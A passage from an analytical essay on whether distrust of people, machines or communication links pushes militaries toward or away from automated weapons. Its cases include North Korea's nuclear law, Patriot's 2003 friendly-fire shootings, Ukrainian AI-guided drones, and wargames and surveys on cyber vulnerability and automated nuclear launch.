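In September 2022, North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces that appears to provide for something close to the automatic launch system the Soviet high command rejected. According to the state news agency's English text, the law gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". A constitutional amendment in September 2023 committed the state to developing its nuclear weapons further, but did not explain what "automatically" meant.

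A machine that launched North Korea's missiles automatically after an attack would need sensors to detect the attack and a link to missiles that were ready to fire. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes a peacetime arrangement in which a committee of the ruling party holds the warheads, and military units collect and mount them only after Kim releases them. The machine could not fire warheads that were still in storage, but this obstacle would be gone once the units had mounted them in a crisis.

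The trigger would still be a problem. Perimeter responds to nuclear explosions, which instruments can detect, but a command system might be "in danger" from a bomb on a bunker, a jammed radio or a computer attack. Deciding which of these counts takes the kind of judgement Eisenhower left to his commanders.

The mention of a plan decided in advance fits standing orders better. Officers would know their targets and would strike them if they lost contact with Kim during an attack. American planners had used "automatic" in the same sense. North Korea has practical reasons for such orders. It shows no sign of putting locks on its weapons, and Narang mentions rumours that its nuclear command once relied on the country's mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam as soon as a crisis began. He thinks it would not be irrational for Kim to give crews the ability to fire once he had ordered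 the weapons made ready.

Or the clause could be mainly a threat. North Korea published it, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and it is obviously aimed at anyone who thinks that killing Kim would prevent a nuclear strike. Such a threat can work even if there is no machine to carry it out and no one has orders to launch. Kim also has reason to hesitate before giving real orders, because a broken cable could trigger them, and a plotter could cut the lines himself and blame the Americans.

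The most likely reading seems to be standing orders backed by a public threat, which need no technology beyond what North Korea is known to have, but a machine remains possible. Arceneaux has limited evidence for classifying the country as "conditional". His inference that Kim would hand over the weapons early rests on North Korea's emphasis on striking first, its weakness against American and South Korean forces, and its leaders' fear of being overthrown. His theory explains the early handover by the same weakness and fear, so North Korea is not an independent test of it.

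### The locks Pakistan refused

Pakistan offers a clear case of a government suspecting a device of disloyalty. American officials once offered to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they worried about extremists there and about the country's readiness to use nuclear weapons first. Pakistan declined. Arceneaux, citing an interview with Feroz Hassan Khan, reports that Pakistan suspected the United States of wanting to plant technology that would make the weapons useless. This is fear of supplier influence, and perhaps of subversion too, since the interference would have been secret.

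Pakistan distrusted American locks for its nuclear weapons, so it built its own of the same kind. The account of this motive comes from a single retired officer, speaking in 2019. Pakistani crews can probably bypass the locks, but fear of a decapitation strike explains the bypass at least as well as doubt about the locks does, because a unit cut off from headquarters would need one even if the locks worked perfectly. Britain turned down the same American technology because it trusted its officers not to fire without orders.

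Fear of disloyal people had much larger effects than fear of disloyal AI. It led Indian leaders to accept delays of hours or days in preparing a strike, and it led Pakistan to screen personnel and fit locks to its weapons. Fear of attack had the opposite effect, putting usable weapons within reach of Pakistani field commanders. In India, distrust of officers now favours more automation, because locks are replacing the separate storage of warheads. No evidence from India or Pakistan shows that either government considered a machine that would fire by itself and chose officers instead. North Korea's law uses the word "automatically", but outsiders cannot tell whether such a machine exists there.

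## How commanders used automated weapons after failures and under jamming

Conventional weapons provide better evidence than nuclear ones because armed forces have used automated ones in war, seen some fail, and then had to decide how much to let them do. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) counted at least thirty countries with defensive weapons that can fire at incoming missiles, rockets or shells by themselves once a person has switched them to automatic. Scharre is a former Pentagon official who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons. One system on his list, the US Army's Patriot, shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

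### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, and its launchers fire interceptors. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks such heavy automation suited Safeguard, which had one task in a war where almost any risk was acceptable. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence a decision other than stopping it.

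When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was impressed and kept relying on the mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody. Over the following years, the Army reduced crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people.

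In the first of the 2003 shootings, Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired under rules that allowed self-defence against such missiles. It had little information to check the computer's classification against. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little data from other radars, and some had weak contact even with their own battalion headquarters. Patriot crews often had only their own screens, unlike the officers who dismissed the false nuclear alarms of June 1980, who had a second source of information.

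Commanders then told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check the target again. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that the system labelled a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the director allowed them to fire without realising it. The first launcher to become ready fired. Its interceptor, which has its own seeker, found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18 that happened to be there.

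The two shootings killed three aircrew. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Every shot then needed specific approval from the Air Force. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. Patriot faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

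The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and destroyed eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the same month, with some sixty batteries monitoring them, and the board estimated that Patriot had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If the true number was two million, two shootings is an error rate of one in a million. Yet two of the eleven objects that Patriot fired on were friendly, because when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even an extremely reliable classifier can produce a high proportion of mistaken targets.

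The board found that the system's largely automatic operation, and training that taught crews to trust the software, would have suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Hawley is less confident that operators can provide such control. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and intervening in the right few seconds. In his experience, developers and users claim to meet the official requirement for human control even when it means little more than "a warm body" at the console. The Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But it did not lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases that include these shootings, places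 more of the blame on how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. If that is right, adding a person at the console does not address the larger cause.

Hawley still does not oppose automation. He thinks a crew that supervised Patriot too closely during a large missile attack would be overwhelmed. Under the inequality from the first section, the same system can warrant close supervision in one situation and more autonomy in another. In Iraq the chance of firing wrongly was high because many friendly aircraft were flying, while a mass attack would increase the harm from failing to fire.

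Patriot is the clearest case so far of people taking back a step from a machine. Commanders restricted it within weeks because of what it had just done. They feared misidentification, and neither Hawley nor the board suggests that anyone suspected Iraqi tampering.

### The robots behind sandbags

In the summer of 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each carried a light machine gun, which a soldier aimed and fired from a remote terminal. The robots could not select targets or fire on their own.

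The following spring, the magazine *Popular Mechanics* reported that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once because a gun had started moving when it should not have. It cited Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. Fahey soon corrected the story in an email to *Wired*'s defence blog, Danger Room, which published it in *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008). He wrote that the robots were still deployed and that the Army would expand its use of armed robots.

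Cynthia Black, a spokeswoman for the maker, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend". She described three occasions on which a robot had moved without a command, all before its 2006 safety certification. One involved a loose wire and another a broken solder joint. In the third, testers left a robot running on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, until its motor overheated and shut down and the robot slid backwards. Foster-Miller had since doubled the wiring and the solder.

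These corrections show that the robots stayed in Iraq, but they were not doing the job the Army had sent them to do. *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson's article for the trade magazine *National Defense*, quoted Robert Quinn, a vice president at Foster-Miller. Quinn said that senior Army leaders were uncomfortable about sending the robots on combat missions, so the robots sat behind sandbags in fixed positions. He asked why the Army did not just put the gun on a tripod. Fahey told a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that the gun had never fired by itself, but that the turret had moved without a command and "everybody lost confidence in it".

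Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* gave a different version. Shortly before the robots left for Iraq, one had rolled without a command at a demonstration for senior officers. The battlefield commander later ordered that the robots be used only as fixed guns.

The accounts disagree about whether the gun or the whole robot moved. Black's claim that every incident came before the 2006 certification does not fit with a demonstration just before the 2007 deployment. Black was defending a product, and Fahey wanted to expand his programme. Nobody disputes that the robots had at some point moved without a command, and there is no claim that any of them ever fired without a command. Quinn's account of the sandbags is probably right, because he worked for the maker and had no obvious reason to invent the Army's discomfort.

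The Army had other reasons to hold back, and if it had badly wanted armed robots it might have simply repaired the loose wire. Developers had rushed the robots to meet an urgent request. Nobody had worked out tactics for them, and Quinn thought nobody could until there were enough robots to train with. The Army authorised the purchase of 80 more, but its acquisition office never asked for the money. Scharre also describes "intense cultural resistance" in the American armed forces to giving combat jobs to uncrewed machines. The Air Force dropped a combat drone in 2006, when the defence budget was growing rapidly and the military was sending thousands of surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan.

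Ukraine did want armed robots. In the summer of 2025, a Ukrainian robot with a heavier machine gun than SWORDS defended an intersection against Russian assaults for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). A remote operator controlled it, as with SWORDS, and drones overhead showed him where the enemy was. It also guarded one place, which Quinn had thought a gun on a tripod could do, but the alternative was to put infantry there.

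### A missile nobody wanted to fire

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile was much more autonomous than Patriot or SWORDS. It served in the US Navy from 1982 to 1994, and Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. A ship or submarine fired it over the horizon towards a place where a Soviet ship had recently been seen. Nobody could redirect the missile after launch. It flew a search pattern, looked for radar signals from Soviet ships, and attacked a ship if it found one.

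The missile had to search for its target because the reported position was old by the time it arrived. At about 500 knots, the missile took half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles, and a ship moving at 30 knots could travel 15 miles in that time. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on a naval history blog, adds that the sighting was usually up to an hour old when the firing ship received it. If it was a full hour old, the target could have moved another 30 miles. It could then be anywhere within 45 miles of its reported position, an area of more than 6,000 square nautical miles that might also contain merchant ships.

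Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it could not reliably distinguish a merchant ship from a warship. Captains might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get permission to fire in any lesser conflict. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The Navy never used the missile in combat.

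A 1980s simulation reported by Naval Gazing suggests that the reluctance was reasonable. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 hit the intended ship, while the Navy had wanted 90 percent to do so. Another 53 hit other enemy ships, and 8, about a tenth of all hits, hit neutral ships.

McGrath also said that he had few missiles and might need them the next day, so he would not have fired one into an area that could turn out to be empty. Congress's audit office, GAO, doubted the project before the missile entered service. Its 1981 report *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* found that nobody had officially approved the need for the missile, that the threat was fairly low, and that the Navy was especially weak at identifying ships beyond the horizon. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short time in service to this targeting problem and to the missile's low speed.

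The missile's poor ability to identify targets is also why captains did not trust it, so these explanations partly overlap with Scharre's. But the missile was just as slow and undiscriminating in 1982 as in 1994, so they do not explain why the Navy withdrew it when it did. The end of the Cold War explains the timing better. It removed the Soviet fleet, and the Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land, which Tomahawks had just become famous for doing in the Gulf War. Distrust probably explains why captains avoided the missile while they had it, though the direct evidence is one officer's recollection about two decades later.

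When Scharre asked what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a datalink over more autonomy, explaining, "You've got to talk to the missile." The Navy later moved in that direction, and by 2017 it was planning a new anti-ship Tomahawk, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 4* says the new version added a target seeker to a missile that already had a datalink. A captain can therefore correct the missile in flight unless the enemy jams the link.

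### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine both sides constantly jam drones' radio links. The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by radio while watching video from its camera. A jammer floods the frequencies with noise, so the drone stops receiving commands or the pilot loses the video. This tends to happen when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to a target that may carry a jammer.

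Onboard guidance takes over the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. A small computer then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers to keep it in view until impact. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that loses its signal several times. Its display then shows that it is waiting for someone to confirm a target, and about six seconds later it has locked on. After that, jamming the pilot's signal no longer stops the attack.

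Longer flights need more automation, because jammers also block or fake the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes a drone that works out where it is by comparing the roads and rivers below it with stored satellite images. Near the target, it switches from manual to autonomous control and analyses live video to identify military equipment. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Ukrainian companies are developing this software as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone.

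Automated weapons vary in how much they do without an operator. A person chooses the FPV drone's target before the machine takes over the steering. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a weekly newsletter. She reports that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance, though those drones may not have selected their own targets. But a September report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), concluded that the technology could not fully replace an operator. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, as reported by Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

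There are better figures for how often AI-guided drones are used than for how often they succeed. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for mid-range fixed-wing strike drones. A defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet flies more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and attack a target by itself. One unnamed source is weak evidence for an exact number, but the use of AI guidance is clearly no longer experimental.

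Nobody has published hit rates for guided and unguided drones under the same jamming. Euromaidan Press links to a *Forbes* report that gives a claimed 80 percent hit rate for Ukrainian AI drones but adds that human pilots are still better. Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) cites combat units' own statistics on an autonomy module said to save more than 30 percent of ground robots. Makers and units that want more equipment have reason to choose flattering numbers.

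Onboard guidance can be worth having even if pilots are more accurate. In an invented example, a pilot with a working link hits 80 percent of the time, the onboard computer hits 50 percent, and jamming cuts the link on 60 percent of approaches. A pilot without the computer then hits 0.4 × 80 = 32 percent of the time. If the computer takes over whenever the link fails, the total rises to 32 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 percent. The computer alone does better than the pilot alone once jamming cuts the link on more than 37.5 percent of approaches.

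McGrath's objection to wasting a missile on an empty patch of sea has much less force when the weapon is a cheap drone. Scharre writes that a modern missile can cost a million dollars or more. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, or about 3,300 euros each.

### The machine and the link

American commanders were unsure how Patriot would label a track, why a robot had moved, or which ship a missile would pick, so they put a person back in the decision or did not use the weapon as designed. Ukrainian units distrust the link between the pilot and the drone, so they let the drone do more on its own. In the inequality, doubts about the machine raise p, the chance that it acts wrongly, while doubts about the link raise q, the chance that people fail to act, because a pilot who cannot reach the drone cannot use it.

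Enemy interference can therefore encourage or discourage automation. Russian jamming gives Ukraine a reason to put guidance on board its weapons. If Russia could alter the guidance software, Ukraine would have a reason to remove it, though none of these accounts describes that happening. Nuclear planners also had to allow for communications failing. The US Navy kept coded locks off its submarines because a message might not get through, and Eisenhower gave his commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons because he might be dead or cut off. These measures left the decision to officers in the field, whereas Ukraine is passing part of it to a computer.

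Each remedy can worsen the other problem. Requiring Air Force approval for every Patriot shot made sense if the computer was unreliable, but it left batteries dependent on communications that the Defense Science Board later found to be poor.

The contrast between Iraq and Ukraine has other causes. Patriot's mistakes killed allied pilots, while a miss by an FPV drone near the front usually wastes only a cheap drone, so Ukraine can tolerate a less reliable machine. The need for speed also favours automation when the links are working, as it did against the Scuds in 1991. Distrust of a link can also lead to a better link instead of automation. Ukraine uses both automated drones and drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes a workshop that builds the fibre-optic kind, which keeps the pilot in charge without radio signals that an enemy could jam.

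Suppliers can disrupt a link too. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service run by the American company SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Onboard guidance would reduce dependence on such services, but it also comes from a supplier, which for the Hornet is another American company.

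## Wargames and surveys on distrust of command systems

Ukrainian units that distrust their radio links let the drone finish the attack by itself. As far as outsiders know, no government has faced the same choice about nuclear weapons at the start of a war, with an enemy inside its command network, so researchers have studied it through wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame, run with 580 players between 2018 and 2020, that is probably the most direct test so far of how fear of subversion affects automation.

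### A cabinet with a hole in its command network

Teams of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country, Our State, with roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Its neighbour, Other State, had a comparable economy, army and nuclear arsenal. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border province, sends in security forces and declares that it will hold the territory by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Nobody played Other State, and a team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second, so every team faced the same events and the researchers could compare their responses.

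About 71 percent of the players were American, 56 percent had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and 16 percent were nuclear experts. They played at places such as the US Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. One session in Bangkok brought together Indian and Pakistani experts.

Each team received two handouts in randomly assigned versions. One covered whether Our State had an exploit, a secret way into Other State's nuclear command network. The other covered whether Other State had an exploit against Our State, which the game calls a vulnerability. Both described an exploit in nearly the same words. It would probably work, would cut off the victim's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time, and might stay secret for a while. Vulnerable teams also read that it was unclear how to fix the problem. The designers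 made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be, so that if players ignored it, weakness could not be the reason.

| Handouts | Teams in first and second scenarios | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 30 and 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 27 and 24 | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 30 and 23 | 28% | 0% |
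| Neither | 28 and 24 | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had an exploit. This is unlikely to be luck. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that even eight nuclear-using teams would all be among the 50 with an exploit, rather than the 47 without one, would be about 1 in 270. The percentages for each group are less reliable, because one team in a group of 25 accounts for four percentage points.

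Players trusted their own exploit far more than the cautious wording justified. In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 percent of teams that also had a vulnerability. Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Many combined it with air strikes or commando raids on Other State's nuclear weapons.

Vulnerability had the opposite effect. No team said it used nuclear weapons for fear that hackers would disable them, although academics commonly worry that a state might fire early for this reason. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that the vulnerability had restrained their nuclear use. Some of this restraint came more from doubt that the weapons would work than from caution, as with the player who said "we didn't think we'd be able to".

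### How many teams automated

Fear of subversion made teams slower to use nuclear weapons. But Schneider and colleagues also write that "many teams" responded to the vulnerability with predelegation, or even by automating nuclear use, and that players "were willing to remove the human from the loop". They do not give the number of teams.

The way they collected the data helps explain why. Each team described its plan in its own words, ticked any of sixteen possible actions, and ranked its objectives. The form, reproduced in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had boxes for nuclear alert, nuclear attack and three kinds of cyber attack, but none for predelegation or automation. A survey then asked players how the vulnerability had affected their plan, and the possible answers were no effect, or more or less use of nuclear or cyber weapons. The data would therefore show that a team had automated control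 of its missiles only if someone wrote that down.

The researchers planned to study predelegation and automation, among other outcomes, and hypothesized that vulnerable teams would favor both more. But they published no comparison between the groups. They did check the teams' written plans for attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, and found that 43 teams proposed them.

What they published on predelegation and automation is four team plans and one player's survey answer, all from teams with a vulnerability:

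- One team would let lower commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and would tell Other State so.
- Another would cut off Other State's command network and announce that every one of Our State's nuclear sites, including submarines, could retaliate after a nuclear attack or if Our State lost the war.
- A third would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces.
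- A fourth would protect its command network "by disabling to bring to an autonomous level".
- The player wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command".

The plan for lower commanders is plainly predelegation, and the one for nuclear sites probably is too. The other three are ambiguous. "Dead hand orders" could be standing instructions to officers, like those that North Korea's nuclear law may refer to. A submarine crew cut off from headquarters is autonomous even if no computer makes any decisions. None of the five clearly describes a machine that would fire without a person.

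The researchers may have better grounds for their reading, since they had all the plans and, for some sessions, notes on what players said. They are also more careful elsewhere, calling the effect secondary in their abstract and referring in their conclusion only to a "potential relationship" between cyber operations and predelegation. Some vulnerable teams moved authority away from the centre, and a few of these chose predelegation. Some may have chosen automation, but the share could be anything from almost none to a sizeable minority.

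But the player who mentioned autonomy also wrote that the vulnerability had encouraged "de-digitization" and a return to analogue command. This is the clearest sign in the published material that fear of subversion led somebody to want less technology. Many teams with the vulnerability planned to patch it, although they had read that nobody knew how, or to demonstrate that their network was resilient. The first section gave reason to expect safeguards like these more often than a retreat from automation.

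### Why the handout favoured delegation

The hack in the game could stop Our State from launching its weapons, but could not launch them. It therefore threatened only the "always" half of the always/never problem, the requirement that weapons always work when ordered. A player who feared the hack had an obvious reason to make the weapons independent of the network.

The first section's invented example shows when this reasoning holds. Officers waiting for orders failed to act with probability 0.3, and the machine with probability 0.05. Their expected losses were 35 and 25. Suppose the hack works eight times in ten and blocks every order when it does. The officers now fail with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, and their expected loss rises to 91. If the hack cannot reach the machine, the machine's expected loss stays at 25, and it looks much better than the officers. If the hack also disables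 the machine, the machine fails with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81, and its expected loss is 101, which is worse than the officers' 91. Commanders with advance permission, like those Eisenhower appointed, have an expected loss of 20 in both cases because they do not need the network.

On these figures, a vulnerable team should choose predelegation, whether or not the enemy can reach the machine. Automation is attractive only to a team that thinks its machine is safe from an enemy who has already broken into its command network. The game's handouts did not describe a hack that could fire Our State's own missiles. If they had, the players might have wanted more people in the launch process.

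Players could also write "autonomous" on a form without having to build the system, test it, persuade the armed forces to accept it or live with it after the crisis. They knew that their own cities were safe, although they do seem to have paid attention to the game. One player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal. In an online session, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who read the same material as a survey.

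### Networks that fail in different ways

In the earlier wargame, a single hack could shut down a country's whole nuclear command. Its designers knew this was realistic only for a highly centralised network with very little backup. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) adds no new wargames, but it argues that the danger depends mainly on the structure of the network, which is a reason to interpret the game's results more narrowly.

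A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of the rest. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them keeps working after losing some, although it costs more and is harder to control. Schneider expects attackers to be more tempted to launch a deliberate first strike against a centralised network, because they can be more confident of blinding the enemy. If nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or data centres, an attack meant to win a conventional battle may also look like the start of a nuclear one.

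A government that fears hacking could build more routes for its orders instead of turning to predelegation or automation. Schneider recommends that states consider distributed networks and manual operations, so that their systems fail gradually. Manual operation would mean people taking back work from machines because of possible subversion, and there has been no example of that so far in this history. Schneider does not report that any state has followed her recommendation. She also thinks that governments unsure of their ability to retaliate may put forces on alert and predelegate authority, but automated launch is not among the responses she expects.

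States keep the number of command hubs small partly because they fear that rogue officers or politicians could launch weapons. This makes each hub a more valuable target for an enemy. A leader who worries about losing the hubs then has a reason to give the weapons back to the officers he was guarding against.

Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyber attacks leave a network running but corrupt its data. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, she recalls watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack as a junior officer in the early 2000s. A more experienced colleague knew which sensors tended to malfunction at which times of day, so Schneider could dismiss one suspicious track and still trust the rest. With today's many merged sensors, she thinks, "I would either believe everything or I would believe nothing."

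The colleague's knowledge helped against malfunctions because faulty sensors tend to fail in familiar ways. It would have helped much less against an enemy who put a false track on a sensor with a good record. Schneider also suspects that AI tools make this worse because their developers design them to make users feel confident, but she has left that question for later work.

### Taking a machine's advice

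Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, makes people less likely to disagree with a machine when it is wrong. Those who advise commanders to keep a human in the loop usually assume that the human will disagree. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI rejected its advice slightly too often. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make an operator worse at catching the machine's mistakes if it leaves him with just enough knowledge to trust it too much.

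Soldiers can be more sceptical when their lives are at stake. In a survey published in 2019 by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, American troops who direct air strikes from the ground preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly forces were under fire. This is only indirect evidence about automation, because a remotely piloted aircraft still has a pilot. The troops may have doubted the radio link, or wanted someone overhead who shared some of their danger.

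The preferences people state in surveys may also have little effect on what they use. A controller under fire will probably take whatever aircraft is available, much as Patriot crews fell back on automatic mode in 1991.

### Distrust as a reason to automate

A machine that people distrust may be useful for frightening an enemy. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because the other driver sees that he can no longer swerve. An automated launch system could similarly make a leader's nuclear threats believable when nobody would otherwise believe them.

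In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. In one version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In another, he threatens to respond with at least one nuclear weapon, and either keeps control of the launch or announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

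The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first, members of the public read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The second and third left out that statement because a real system might have an override. The table shows how people's answers changed when the explicit threat was automated.

| | 800 adults, 2023 | About 1,060 adults, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
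| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Significantly higher | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Significantly lower | No significant difference | Down about 9 points |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Significantly higher | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

The politicians thought the automated threat was no more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an AI launch system would give them a better excuse for backing down, but the experiment tested neither explanation. Automation also had a modest effect, moving the politicians' average by 0.18 on a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin.

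Members of the public thought that automation made an accidental launch much more likely, while members of Parliament put the risk at about 28 percent with automation and 26 percent without it. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith that a government would test such a system before using it. Because politicians are closer to real decisions, this difference is a reason for caution about surveys of the public, although experiments on elites and ordinary citizens usually give similar results outside nuclear policy.

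These respondents were judging an enemy's machine and were not asked whether Britain should build one. Their answers therefore show what a government might gain from automation, but not whether fear would deter it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz write that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear launch. They cite malfunction and hacking as separate dangers, and add that political leaders are often "loath to cede personal control". That last reason would apply even to a machine that could not malfunction or be hacked.

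The experiments cannot separate fear that a command system will be subverted from fear that it will malfunction. Respondents who estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake could have been imagining a faulty radar or a hacker. The cyber wargame varied the threat of subversion but had no group whose command network was merely unreliable. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser appeared to be, but not whom it served.

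A better test would tell all players that a launch system fails at the same rate, but give them different reasons for the failures, such as a worn part, an enemy's interference or a supplier's refusal to cooperate. Players would then choose between the machine and an officer. If their choices varied with the reason given, disloyalty would matter beyond the risk of failure. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk. The Hoover Institution hosts the materials for the cyber wargame publicly, although data collection for that series has ended.

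A leader who wants to frighten an enemy with an automated system also has difficulty proving that it exists. He is unlikely to share its code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it, and he has an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim to have such a system might be more believable from an autocratic government known to distrust its own military.

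## Rulers who distrust their own officers, and China's party army

An autocrat who distrusts his army has a reason to automate it even without foreign enemies. Soldiers can refuse orders, especially orders to fire on their own people, and rulers have always needed many of them to obey. Machines that obeyed every order would end that dependence. If rulers think this way, their distrust of people will speed up automation unless they distrust machines more.

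China is a good test of the argument. Its ruling party has worried about the army's loyalty for decades, and its leader, Xi Jinping, has removed most of his top commanders while the army buys AI.

### The general who objected

On 18 May 1989, as student protesters occupied Tiananmen Square, General Xu Qinxian left the Beijing hospital where he was recovering from a kidney stone to attend a meeting at the regional military headquarters. He commanded the elite 38th Group Army, based about 90 miles from the capital. The region's political commissar and other leaders ordered him to bring it to Beijing and enforce martial law, according to the indictment in the transcript of his court martial, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order*. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* puts his contingent at about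 15,000 of an initial 50,000 troops.

The trial was secret until a six-hour recording appeared online in late 2025. Historians of the protests told The New York Times they saw no reason to doubt the recording.

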